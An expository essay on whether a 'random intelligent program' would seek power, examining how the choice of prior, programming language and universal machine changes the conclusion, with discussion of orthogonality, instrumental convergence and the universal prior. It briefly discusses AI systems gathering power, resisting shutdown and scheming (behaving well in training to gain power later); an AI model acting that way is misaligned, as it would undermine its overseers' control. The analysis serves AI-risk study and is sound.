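# Random Programs and AI Motives: How the Choice of Prior Affects the Conclusion

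## The argument from random programs

Nobody knows how the most capable AI systems of the future will work inside, yet people have made confident predictions about what those systems will want. One way to make such a prediction is to imagine drawing programs at random from the set of all possible computer programs until one is intelligent. If most intelligent programs would gather resources and resist shutdown, then an AI system known only to be intelligent will probably do the same. If most would do their task and stop, the system will probably do that instead. Writers on AI risk have reached both conclusions from much the same thought experiment.

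A program here is a finite string of bits that tells a machine what to do with its input, and its length is the number of bits. Symbols from any other alphabet can be encoded as bits. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Alan Turing described the first one in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one too, apart from its limited memory. Universal machines can interpret the same string differently, so a string that plays chess on one may produce gibberish on another. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing a programming language.

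A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any evidence is considered. Here the hypotheses are the programs that the draw might produce, so a prior gives each program a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. Conditioning updates the weights when evidence arrives. It sets the weight of every program that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the remaining weights by the same factor so that they add up to 1 again.

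With these terms the argument has four steps:

1. Choose a space of programs, for instance all strings up to some length on some universal machine.
2. Weight the space, by putting a prior over the programs in it.
3. Filter for intelligence, by conditioning on the program passing some test.
4. Read off the motives of the programs that remain, and add up the weight of those with the motive in question.

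What comes out is a single fraction. Write F for passing the filter and M for having the motive:

P(M | F) = (total weight of programs that pass F and have M) ÷ (total weight of programs that pass F)

Suppose there are only four programs, A, B, C and D, with prior weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. D fails the intelligence test, and of the other three, only C would gather power. Those three have a total weight of 0.4, and dividing each weight by that total gives A and B a probability of 25% each and C 50%. The probability of a power-gathering program is therefore 50%. If all four programs had equal prior weights, it would be one in three. If the prior weights were 0.01, 0.01, 0.38 and 0.6, it would be 95%.

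The other steps also involve decisions. Choosing a space of programs assumes that minds are programs. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy 2014) adopts this premise openly, equating all minds with software before trying to describe the space they occupy. The idea of such a space goes back at least to 1984, when the philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds." The argument also requires deciding how demanding the test of intelligence should be and how to identify a program's motives from its bits. But the weighting is the step people most often leave out when they make the argument in conversation, probably because "a random program" sounds well defined without it.

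### Yudkowsky's map of possible minds

Much of the discussion of "mind space" in the AI-risk literature traces back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that asking what artificial intelligences will be like is a trick question, because it presupposes that AIs form a natural class. Humans form one only because they all share a brain architecture. He suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years.

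He then draws a map on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. The dot sits inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which are smarter than people but still recognisably people. Around that is a larger region of posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into. These regions all lie within a sphere of minds in general, which also includes AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere is part of a still larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection belongs in that space but outside the sphere, because it produces complex designs without being a mind.

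The essay's only calculation concerns the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are two to the power of a trillion strings of exactly that length, a number with about 300 billion digits, and adding the shorter strings roughly doubles it. Yudkowsky concludes that any claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false, while any claim that at least one such mind exists has as many chances to be true. He advises readers to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space".

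"Chances" is a loose word here, because a number of candidates is not a probability. Some universal claims are true however many candidates there are. For example, every mind in the trillion-bit space fits in a trillion bits. The reasoning works better as a point about the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that every sufficiently intelligent mind becomes kind has to rule out an astronomical number of designs, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. The exact figure hardly matters. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, supposes a billion binary design choices instead of a trillion bits, and another version of the passage uses a million.

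The essay does not give the probability that a mind falls in any particular region of the diagram, and the sizes of the regions do not indicate it. Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the posthuman region takes up about half of the diagram, although the minds that humans have any reasonable chance of creating must be a minute part of all possible minds.

### "Some" and "most"

A picture like this can be used to support two different claims. The existence claim is that at least one mind in the space has a given property, such as being highly intelligent and caring only about paperclips. The frequency claim is that most minds in the space, or most of the intelligent ones, have the property. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues for a strong form of the existence claim, covering nearly any logically consistent property one can imagine. The Arbital entry explicitly separates the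 two claims. After discussing "every" and "at least one", it adds that nothing in the argument prevents people from thinking about what most mind designs are like, but its count of designs does not address that question.

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. In its careful versions, it is an existence claim. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) defends the restricted form that high-intelligence agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal, and asks the reader to consider it by picturing the space of all possible algorithms. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says that the thesis requires at least one such agent to be possible somewhere in the whole design space, and that it need not hold for every architecture or every way of building agents.

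An existence claim needs no prior. In the four-program example, producing C is enough to establish that some intelligent program gathers power, and this stays true whether the final probability is a third, a half or 95%. The frequency claim avoids a prior only if "most" refers to a headcount in a finite space, where one of the three survivors gathers power whatever the weights. Anyone who then expects that a particular system will probably be like the majority has treated the survivors as equally likely, which is itself a prior. Without a limit on program length, even the headcount fails, because anyone can pad a program with instructions that do nothing, so there are infinitely many programs of each kind.

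People did make the frequency claim bluntly. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, includes the statement that a random mind pulled from the space of all possible minds would have very low odds of being friendly to humans. In a passage quoted in *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft LessWrong post, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reported hearing the claim from Anna Salamon of SIAI, with the odds at "effectively zero". Goertzel had earlier tried to reconstruct the institute's reasoning in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, complaining that he could find no clear statement of it. His version ends with a superhuman system whose architecture is among the "vast majority" that fit badly with human values.

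Goertzel answered that the odds for a random mind are irrelevant because nobody proposes to build one. He and others meant to build a mind with a roughly human-like architecture and to raise it with care. This is a fair objection if the random draw is taken literally. But the draw can also represent uncertainty about which design will be built, with some weight given to each possibility. In that case, Goertzel's plans are evidence that should shift the weights, and the dispute is about which weights are reasonable.

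*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how easily people move from a claim about "some" to a claim about "most". It cites a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why anyone should expect to hit the target without a specific reason to think "we will be sampling from an extremely tiny section" of a vast space. Sampling concerns frequency, but the orthogonality thesis as Armstrong states it doesn't mention sampling. The post also reports two informal polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The polls show little about how common the mistake is, because the samples are tiny and some people in the first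 poll may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical implication". But they suggest that a change of wording can move people from one claim to the other.

Gyges thinks the slide from possibility to probability was there from the start. He reads the 2008 essay as the opening of a counting argument, an inference from "more of the possible systems have property X" to "the system we get will probably have property X". He compares it to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins for evolution to have found them. He concedes that the essay by itself may only mean to establish possibility. His better evidence is a later text, which follows a statement of the orthogonality thesis with an explicit appeal to a random draw: a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would be unlikely to have preferences people would find worthwhile.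 Similar arguments have since appeared in narrower disputes, such as whether training will produce AI systems that scheme, meaning that they behave well in training in order to gain power later. All of these arguments need probability weights for the possible systems, and the size of the space of systems does not provide them.

### A dispute over "random"

The missing prior came up directly in 2018, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Against Instrumental Convergence*. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The post used the random draw to argue against the usual conclusion, claiming that most minds in "mindspace", even most of the useful ones, would do what they were selected to do and little else.

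One commenter asked what the author meant by a "random program". The natural reading is a program drawn from some distribution over all possible programs, but the author had not named a distribution. The commenter said that without one, any claim about how likely a random program is to do something is largely meaningless, because for any such claim one can construct a distribution that makes it true.

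A prior can put nearly all its weight on two programs that pass the filter, one with the motive and one without. Depending on how the weight is divided between them, the probability of the motive can be 1%, 99% or anything in between. This requires only that both programs exist, which the 2008 essay leads one to expect for almost any property. The existence claim therefore doesn't support a claim about frequency, since it guarantees that some priors will make the motive likely and others will make it unlikely.

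The author replied, "Frankly I don't think it matters", and said that the claims were not sensitive to the distribution, apart from some convoluted ones, and that naming a distribution would not help either side. For cases that need rigour, the author nevertheless gave a procedure that is almost the whole four-step argument. It starts from a natural length-based distribution over all Turing machines (Turing's idealised computers), discards those that fail some fairly simple test, such as classifying a given set of cat pictures correctly, rescales the remaining weights and draws a machine. The author added that "random" could mean nearly anything not entirely intentional, and used an analogy to show why the details are harmless. One method picks a random point on a world map and moves to the nearest point 2 km above sea level. Another keeps picking random points until one is at that height.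 The author expected the two methods to give different but close distributions.

The two methods give quite different results. Hawaii has volcanoes more than 4 km high, and it stands in an expanse of ocean thousands of kilometres across with no other ground that reaches the required height. Under the first method, every starting point in that expanse ends up on Hawaii. Under the second, the chance of choosing Hawaii is roughly its share of the world's high ground, which is almost zero. Whether this matters depends on the question. The air at the chosen point is always thinner than at sea level under both methods, but the probability that the point is on an island differs greatly between them. For programs, then, two reasonable-looking priors have to agree about motives, not just resemble each other in general.

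The post gives a reason to doubt that they do. One of its caveats is that simple utility-maximizing minds, though uncommon, might be the smallest minds able to pass the tests. A length-based distribution gives the most weight to the shortest programs, so if the caveat is true, the distribution the author used in the comments could favour the minds that the post describes as rare.

The commenter's point does not settle the matter either. Nobody would put almost all of a prior's weight on two hand-picked programs before looking at what the programs do, and the 2018 post's author had excluded convoluted distributions. A legitimate way to show that the choice of distribution hardly matters is to prove the result for a whole class of distributions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses random goals instead of random programs. It defines "randomly generated" through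 conditions that many distributions can meet, including that swapping the utilities of different outcomes leaves the probability unchanged and that no region of possible utility functions is ruled out in advance. Any result that follows from the conditions alone holds for every distribution that meets them. The 2018 post contains no such result, and its author admitted to having struggled to find anything even remotely rigorous.

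The remaining dispute concerns a handful of priors over programs, proposed for reasons unrelated to AI motives, rather than every possible distribution. These priors assign equal weight to every program up to some length, weights that shrink as programs get longer, or weights that also shrink with running time. It is still unclear whether they agree about the motives of most intelligent programs. If they do, the author was right to dismiss the commenter's question about the choice of prior; otherwise, the commenter was right to ask it.

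## Equal weights and length-based weights over programs

No prior can give every program the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many programs. If each had a weight of one in a million, the first million would use up all the probability and the next would push the total above 1. Any smaller positive weight would also push the total above 1 after enough programs. If every program had a weight of zero, the total would be zero instead of 1. Some mathematicians use looser rules, under which the probability of an infinite set of programs need not equal the sum of the individual programs' probabilities. These rules allow equal weights, but only if each weight is zero.

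Equal weights require a limit on program length. A prior over all programs needs weights that approach zero as length increases, because at most a million programs can have a weight of one in a million or more, so every program past some length must have less than that. This is a weak argument for favouring short programs, though people sometimes present it as a mathematical reason to do so. A prior can give longer programs more weight than shorter ones up to a billion bits, with weights decreasing only after that. Randomly shuffling any prior's weights among the programs also produces a prior that meets the condition.

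Counting the strings of each length shows roughly how fast the weights must fall as length increases. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and their total weight can be at most 1, so their average weight is at most 2^-n. Not every string can have a weight of exactly 2^-n, because the strings of each length would then have a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. The universal prior can still give each n-bit program a weight of 2^-n because it restricts which strings count as programs.

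### Coin flips on the input tape

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, developed the universal prior. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he says he discovered it in 1960 and describes it as the probability distribution over the outputs of a universal computer with random input. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he assigned a sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that produce it.

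The machine reads its input from a tape, one bit at a time and in one direction. A fair coin flip sets each bit, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the machine runs whatever program the flips spell out. The machine must detect where the program ends, which it can do if no valid program is the beginning of another. A machine with this property is called prefix-free, or self-delimiting. The toy language below has four programs, and each computes something from two further bits on a separate tape.

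| Program | What it computes from two input bits | Coin-flip weight | Three-bit strings that begin with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | 1/2 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| 10 | always 1 | 1/4 | 100, 101 |
| 110 | 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 (AND) | 1/8 | 110 |
| 111 | 1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0 (XOR) | 1/8 | 111 |

The flips begin with 10 a quarter of the time, because the 1 and the 0 each have a chance of one half. By the same reasoning, they begin with any given n-bit program with probability 2^-n. No run of flips can begin with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. If 1 and 10 were both valid programs, every run that starts with 10 would be counted twice.

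On a universal prefix-free machine U, the weight of an output x is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

m(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, summed over all programs p with U(p) = x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and U(p) = x means that U halts and outputs x when given p. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* describes m(x) as the probability that a stream of random bits begins with a program that makes U output x.

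Solomonoff's own derivation, in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, allows programs that produce output forever, as an AI agent might. He collects all the inputs that make the machine print something starting with x, drops every input that extends another in the collection, and adds up 2^-n for the rest, where n is the input's length in bits. Machine Learning Subwiki's *Equivalence of random coinflips view and minimal programs view* gives an example small enough to check by hand. If the first bit is 1, the machine halts without printing anything. If the first bit is 0, it prints x and reads another bit. It then halts if that bit is 0, or prints y and halts if it is 1. The two-bit inputs that produce output starting with x are 00 and 01, each with a weight of one quarter, for a total of one half. The single bit 0 is enough to make the machine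 print x, and its weight is also one half.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin named the sum of 2^-|p| over all halting programs Ω. He and most other writers describe it as the probability that a random program halts. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) objects that no probability distribution over finite strings gives that answer. Its proof covers distributions that give equal weight to all strings of the same length. Under any of these, an n-bit string has a weight of at most 2^-n, and usually less because the weights across all lengths must add up to 1, so the halting programs' total weight is less than Ω. The objection doesn't apply to the coin-flip derivation, which assigns probabilities to infinite sequences of flips. Ω is the probability that such a sequence begins with a halting program. It is less than 1 because some sequences start computations that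 never finish, but the four-step argument divides by the total weight of the surviving programs, so this doesn't affect its result.

### Filling the spare bits

The last column of the table gives every three-bit string equal weight. Of the eight strings, four begin with 0, two begin with 10, one is 110 and one is 111. If the machine ignores whatever comes after a complete program, then given a random three-bit string it runs the four programs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as the coin-flip weights. Shorter programs get more weight because they leave more spare bits, and there are more ways to fill them.

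The same thing happens at any length L. An n-bit program leaves L − n spare bits, which can take 2^(L−n) values, so the program begins 2^(L−n) of the 2^L strings of that length, a share of 2^-n. Equal weights at a fixed length therefore match the universal prior exactly for every program that fits, and leave out only programs longer than L bits. A comment under Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes assuming equal weights at one length, then letting that length grow without limit, as a standard justification of the universal prior.

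Ordinary programming languages don't ignore trailing bits, but they allow comments and unreachable code, which have the same effect. In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) considered a 1,000-bit program, p1, and a 2,000-bit program, p2, that make different predictions about a video of a whirlpool. There are nearly 2^1000 ways to pad p1 to about 2,000 bits with a string that never runs, so at that length almost 2^1000 programs make p1's prediction and one makes p2's. The universal prior then seems to penalise p2 for its length as well. Bushnaq wondered whether this rewards simplicity twice, and whether equal weights for all programs up to some enormous length, such as 10^90 bytes, would do almost as well.

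Under the universal prior, p1's shortness does not count twice. As one reply pointed out, whatever junk fits into p1 also fits into p2. Another reply showed how little the padded copies of p1 weigh. Each is 2,000 + g bits long, where g is the small number of bits that mark where the junk starts and stops. Its weight is 2^-(2000+g), so 2^1000 copies together weigh 2^-(1000+g). The original p1 weighs 2^-1000, so if g is 20, the copies add about a millionth of that. Junk of other lengths adds more, but on a prefix-free machine the markers have to get longer as the junk does, and this kind of padding can at most double p1's weight. It raises p2's weight by the same factor, so p1's prediction keeps its advantage of 2^1000 to one.

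With equal weights, p1 outweighs p2 only because it has more padded copies. If programs are limited to L bits and markers are 20 bits long, then for large enough L, 2^(L−1019) programs run p1, with or without padding, and 2^(L−2019) run p2. The ratio is again 2^1000.

The limit has to be far above the lengths of both programs, though. At 2,010 bits, p2 fits, but the ten spare bits are too few for the markers that padding requires. That leaves one copy of p2 and 2^991 copies of p1, so the ratio is off by a factor of 512. At 1,999 bits, p2 doesn't fit, so its probability is zero.

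One participant asked what a length limit had to do with the universal prior, which has none. Bushnaq answered that he found it interesting that equal weights below a limit seem to work fine. He had come to the question from neural networks, where a uniform prior over a network's weights may favour simple functions in a similar way. Another commenter argued that exponential decay is "the least possible penalisation of length", because the number of programs grows exponentially. That is true of the average weight at each length, but not of every program. The commenter added that the number of *shortest* programs for different outputs also grows exponentially, so the result doesn't come only from counting padded copies.

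For the argument about AI motives, this means that two of the obvious readings of "a random program" give nearly the same result. Suppose that, among the minds in Yudkowsky's essay that fit in a trillion bits, the shortest one that gathers power needs a billion bits and the shortest one that does not needs a billion and ten. Suppose also that the only other programs of either kind are padded copies of these two. Equal weights then favour the power-gatherer by about a thousand to one, just as the universal prior does, even though ten bits is little more than one letter of text. Someone who doubts that short programs deserve extra weight therefore can't avoid the problem by weighting all programs equally.

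### One short program against many long ones

In practice, an output also gets weight from programs that work in quite different ways, and not just from padded copies of one program. The coding theorem limits how much these can add. Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Then

2^-K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ c × 2^-K(x)

where c depends on the machine but not on x.

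The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program is one of those in the sum. To prove the right-hand one, we run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and tally the total weight of the programs that have halted with each output. Whenever an output's tally passes a new power of two, such as 2^-50, we give that output a codeword of about 50 bits. There are enough codewords because the tallies add up to at most 1. A program can then consist of this search routine followed by a codeword, and print the output that the routine assigns to that codeword. An output with a total weight of 2^-50 therefore has a program of about 50 bits plus the length of the routine. This means that many long programs together cannot give an output much weight unless it also has a fairly short program.

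A "fairly short" search routine could take 400 bits, in which case the construction allows c to be as large as 2^400, or about 10^120. The theorem is therefore useful for comparing outputs whose complexities differ by thousands of bits, but not for deciding whether a motive has a probability of 30% or 70%.

The theorem also applies to finite outputs, such as a record of what a program did during a test. A program that acts as an agent computes a function, with a response to every possible input, and Lang thinks the theorem probably fails for functions. The construction has to determine whether two programs produce the same thing. It can do this for finite outputs by waiting for both programs to finish and comparing the results, but for functions it would have to compare their answers to infinitely many inputs, which no algorithm can do in general. Lang allows that an entirely different proof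 might succeed. If the theorem does fail for functions, a kind of behaviour can have a large weight because exponentially many long programs produce it, even though no short one does. Finding the simplest intelligent program would then not be enough to learn how most intelligent programs, by weight, behave.

### Equal weights over functions

The spare-bits argument relies on many strings computing the same function. A different prior removes that effect by giving every function equal weight, however many programs compute it. With two input bits there are four possible inputs, each of which can have the output 0 or 1, so there are 16 functions and each has a weight of 1/16. Suppose that the outputs for three of the inputs are known, and all three are 0. Only two functions fit:

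| Function | Output for 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Probability with equal weights over functions | Probability in the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 20% |

In the toy language, the program for "always 0" had a weight of 1/2 and the one for AND had 1/8, which rescale to 80% and 20%. The three known zeros raised the probability of a 0 in the last column from 62.5% to 80%. With equal weights over functions, that probability was 50% before any outputs were known and stayed at 50% afterwards. If the known outputs had been 0, 1 and 1, the two remaining functions would have been OR and XOR, again with 50% each.

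When every function has equal weight, more data does not help predict the remaining outputs. With ten input bits and one output bit, there are 1,024 inputs and 2^1024 functions. Even after 1,023 zeros, the last output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because for every function that outputs 0 on the last input, exactly one other function outputs 1 there and agrees with it on all the other inputs.

Lang draws the same contrast for the history of the universe. If coin flips produced the history directly, past observations would not help to predict the next one. He connects this with the "no free lunch" theorems, roughly the claim that no learning method is better than any other in advance. If coin flips instead produce a program and a machine computes the history from it, regular histories become likely, because short programs can generate them. Solomonoff bounds the universal prior's total prediction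 error in this case. If a b-bit program generates the data, the expected total squared error is less than b × ln √2, or about 0.35b, however long the sequence runs. For a fixed sequence from a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347. Predicting every bit at 50% gives a squared error of 0.25 per bit, so the total passes 347 in fewer than 1,400 bits.

Suppose the argument about AI motives used a uniform prior over functions, and the filter were a test with a thousand questions. Nearly all the functions that passed would respond at random to everything outside the test. They would have no particular tendency to gather power or to keep behaving intelligently. Assuming that all possibilities are equally likely therefore gives opposite results depending on whether the possibilities are programs or functions. This ambiguity resembles the one in Bertrand's paradox in geometry, and the AI researchers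 Evan Hubinger and Nora Belrose have disagreed over it in the case of scheming.

### Programs that never halt

Some programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case which ones do. So although the universal prior is well defined, nobody can compute its weights exactly. One can approximate m(x) from below by running programs for longer and adding their weights as they finish. The same method does not approximate P(M | F), the share of the intelligent programs that have the motive, from below. As more programs pass the filter, the numerator and the denominator can both rise, so the estimate can move in either direction and has no known margin of error.

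Solomonoff thought a prediction method had to be uncomputable to be able to find every regularity. Sterkenburg's thesis on universal prediction presents an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows why no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable method, we can construct a sequence by calculating, at each step, the probability the method assigns to each possible next bit, and then choosing a bit with a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it.

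Halting also complicates equal weights. Calude and Stay point out in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that, on a self-delimiting machine, the share of N-bit strings that are halting programs goes to zero as N grows, because more and more of the strings extend a shorter halting program. In the spare-bits argument, such strings count as copies of the shorter program, so the argument is unaffected. On an ordinary universal machine, where one program can be the beginning of another, the share stays above zero for large N, but it is uncomputable and depends on the machine. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) prove in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that the fraction of programs that halt does not converge as programs get longer, but keeps moving up and down.

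Raising the length limit may not settle what "most programs" do, even for a property as basic as halting. On a prefix-free machine that ignores leftover bits, the share of strings that halt does settle. A string that begins with a halting program still begins with it when more bits are added to the end, so the share never falls as the limit rises, and it approaches Ω.

Calude and Stay's main result is that, for any acceptable risk, a tester can compute a time after which a program that is still running has at most that chance of ever halting. They assume a computable probability distribution over running times, and any such distribution already makes most long times improbable. The result therefore can't show independently that slow programs are unimportant.

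### Few programs or short programs

People often defend length-based weights by pointing out that simple rules that fit the data tend to keep working. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2022) argues that Solomonoff's theory cannot justify a preference for simplicity, and that the theory's apparent simplicity principle comes from an assumption of effectiveness (roughly, computability). A separate theorem in machine learning guarantees that a short rule that fits past data will probably do well on new data. Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorem but thinks shortness has little to do with the guarantee.

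If a two-class classification rule has an error rate of at least q, the probability that it classifies n independent examples all correctly is at most (1 − q)^n. With N candidate rules, the probability that at least one rule this inaccurate classifies every example correctly is at most N(1 − q)^n. This bound is lower for short rules because there are fewer of them. For example, about a million rules can be written as 20-bit strings, so with 1,000 examples and an error rate of 2%, the bound is about 0.0018.

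Shalizi then numbers all the rules and considers only those with the number m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than n. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules. They are enormous, and for m = 7 the number alone takes about 2.3 million bits to write out. Yet the bound is about 0.0000003, thousands of times lower than for the 20-bit rules. Any guarantee of this kind from a safety test depends on how few candidates there were before the test, and covers only situations like the ones tested.

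The example is slightly flawed because "rule number 7^(7^7)" is itself a short description. But any 168 rules would give the same bound, even 168 picked at random from the million-bit programs, as long as someone fixes the list before seeing the data. A defender of short programs can still reply that eight bits are enough to pick out any rule on the list, so all 168 are short in a language that has the list built in. Shalizi says something close to this in a remark on later work about "anti-Occam" algorithms, which favour complexity. He writes that these algorithms depend on how one chooses to represent the rules, but that algorithms favouring simplicity do too.

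## How the choice of programming language changes the count

Building a list of rules into a language gives every rule on the list a short program, and the same can be done for any single output. Müller gives an extreme case in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Take an ordinary prefix-free universal machine and a string of a million coin flips. The string almost certainly has no short program on this machine, so its weight under the universal prior is about 2^-1,000,000. A second machine prints the million-bit string if the input is a single 0. If the input begins with 1, it drops the 1 and treats the rest as the first machine would. The second machine is also universal, because it can run every program of the first with one extra bit added, but it gives the string a weight of more than one half.

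### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Some string makes U imitate V, which means that when U gets this string followed by any input, it does what V would do with that input alone. The string is in effect an interpreter for V's language, written in U's. Let a be the length of the shortest one. If V has a k-bit program for some output, U can produce the same output from the interpreter followed by that program, which takes a + k bits. This gives the invariance theorem:

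K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + a, for every output s

The same reasoning works in the other direction, with b as the length of the shortest string that makes V imitate U. So for any output, the shortest programs on the two machines differ in length by at most a constant c, the larger of a and b. *Law without law* (2017) notes that people use such inequalities to justify picking any universal machine and defining everything relative to it. Müller proves the theorem for both functions and outputs, so it also covers programs that act as agents.

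The constant matters even for programs of a billion bits, because weights depend on it exponentially. Each of V's programs also runs on U with a bits added, so any kind of behaviour keeps at least 2^-a of its weight when we switch from V to U. It can also gain weight, by a factor of at most 2^b. If power-gathering programs gain the full 2^b and the others lose the full 2^a, the odds between them change by a factor of 2^(a+b). A conclusion based on a 20-bit difference in length is therefore guaranteed to hold on both machines only if the two interpreters together take fewer than 20 bits. If they take exactly 20, the odds could be even on one machine and about a million to one on the other, for or against power-gathering programs.

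In the earlier example, the power-gatherer was ten bits shorter than its rival and so about a thousand times as likely. Suppose that another language has a built-in routine that makes the rival 20 bits shorter, and that every program that doesn't use the routine gets one bit longer. The power-gatherer is now 11 bits longer than its rival, so the rival is about two thousand times as likely.

Interpreters for practical languages run to many thousands of bits. Shorter ones may exist, but finding the shortest is also uncomputable. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the effect of changing languages. The difference in length between two programs may be nearly the same in two ordinary languages, even if the interpreter from one language to the other is long. If every power-gathering program were a million bits longer than the shortest program of the other kind, no ordinary change of language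 would reverse the order. But two programs could share all their planning machinery and differ only in a brief description of a goal. The difference in length might then be a few dozen bits, which a change of language could reverse.

### Convergence and its limits

Two programming languages can lead to opposite predictions from the same data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses a sequence that has so far consisted of ten zeros to test the common reply that the choice of language stops mattering once enough data arrives. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter. The universal prior for a Python-like machine should therefore favour another zero. But a different machine could have "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic instruction, and its universal prior could favour a one.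 The theory has no rule for deciding which machine is the natural one.

The reply relies on a theorem from Bayesian statistics about two priors over infinite sequences. Both priors must give every finite beginning a positive probability, and the first must give zero probability to any event that the second gives zero probability. As both priors are updated on more of the sequence, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero, except perhaps on a set of sequences that the first prior gives zero probability. Universal priors for different machines (rescaled so that their probabilities add up properly) meet these conditions because each gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

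The events in this theorem are facts about the sequence, such as its next thousand bits. Two programs with different motives can produce exactly the same sequence in every test so far. Conditioning then multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the prior. If the power-gatherer is a thousand times as likely as the other program under one language and two thousand times less likely under another, a billion more tests that both programs pass will leave both ratios unchanged. The two languages can still give the same prediction for the next test.

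The motives may show up in the sequence eventually, for instance if one program starts to gather power on its first day without supervision. The theorem covers that event, but it gives no date by which the two priors must agree about it. For any date, there is a language in which a program that changes its behaviour the day after is short. Similarly, guarantees that limit the number of errors don't limit when they happen. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that Solomonoff's method makes finitely many errors on a computable source if a predictor who knows the true probabilities would too. One of those errors can be the prediction for the day when the program's behaviour changes.

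Neth finds a further problem with using a universal prior in practice. The prior is uncomputable, so people have to approximate it, for example by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. By Putnam's argument, any computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them. Neth illustrates this with two very crude priors. One treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and the other assigns all its probability to a sequence of only zeros. However many zeros arrive, the first gives the next zero a probability of 50% and the second gives it 100%. Neth also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something a second rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two polarizing, meaning that shared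 evidence pushes their disagreement towards the maximum.

Defenders of universal priors must therefore choose between uncomputable priors that are guaranteed to converge and computable approximations that may never converge, however much evidence comes in. They could restrict themselves to approximations that all rule out the same events, but each of these would then exclude some computable sequence in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. They could also say that the approximations only help them calculate with an uncomputable prior that they actually hold, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold such a prior.

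An uncomputable prior is less of a problem for the argument about AI motives than for a forecaster, because the argument uses the prior only in a thought experiment. But accepting such a prior would preserve only the convergence of predictions about observations, which does not change the ratio between the two motives.

### The search for a natural machine

If data cannot pick out the right language, one could try to weight the languages themselves. Müller saw a way to do this in his own example, where the contrived machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate.

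To quantify this idea, he defined a random walk over universal machines. We start at any machine and feed it a random bit. It then responds to further input just as some other machine would have from the start, so we count this as a step to that machine. If one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is not universal, the walk takes the other. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it began, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging the universal priors with these weights would give a prior that is not tied to any one language.

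On the set of all universal machines, the walk does not settle into stable weights. Müller proves this by constructing an endless series of machines. The first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If every bit a machine reads is zero, it turns into a fixed universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The chance of moving on every time is the product of all these numbers, about 29%. A walk that starts at the first machine therefore has at least that chance of never returning, which is incompatible with stable weights. Müller likens the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

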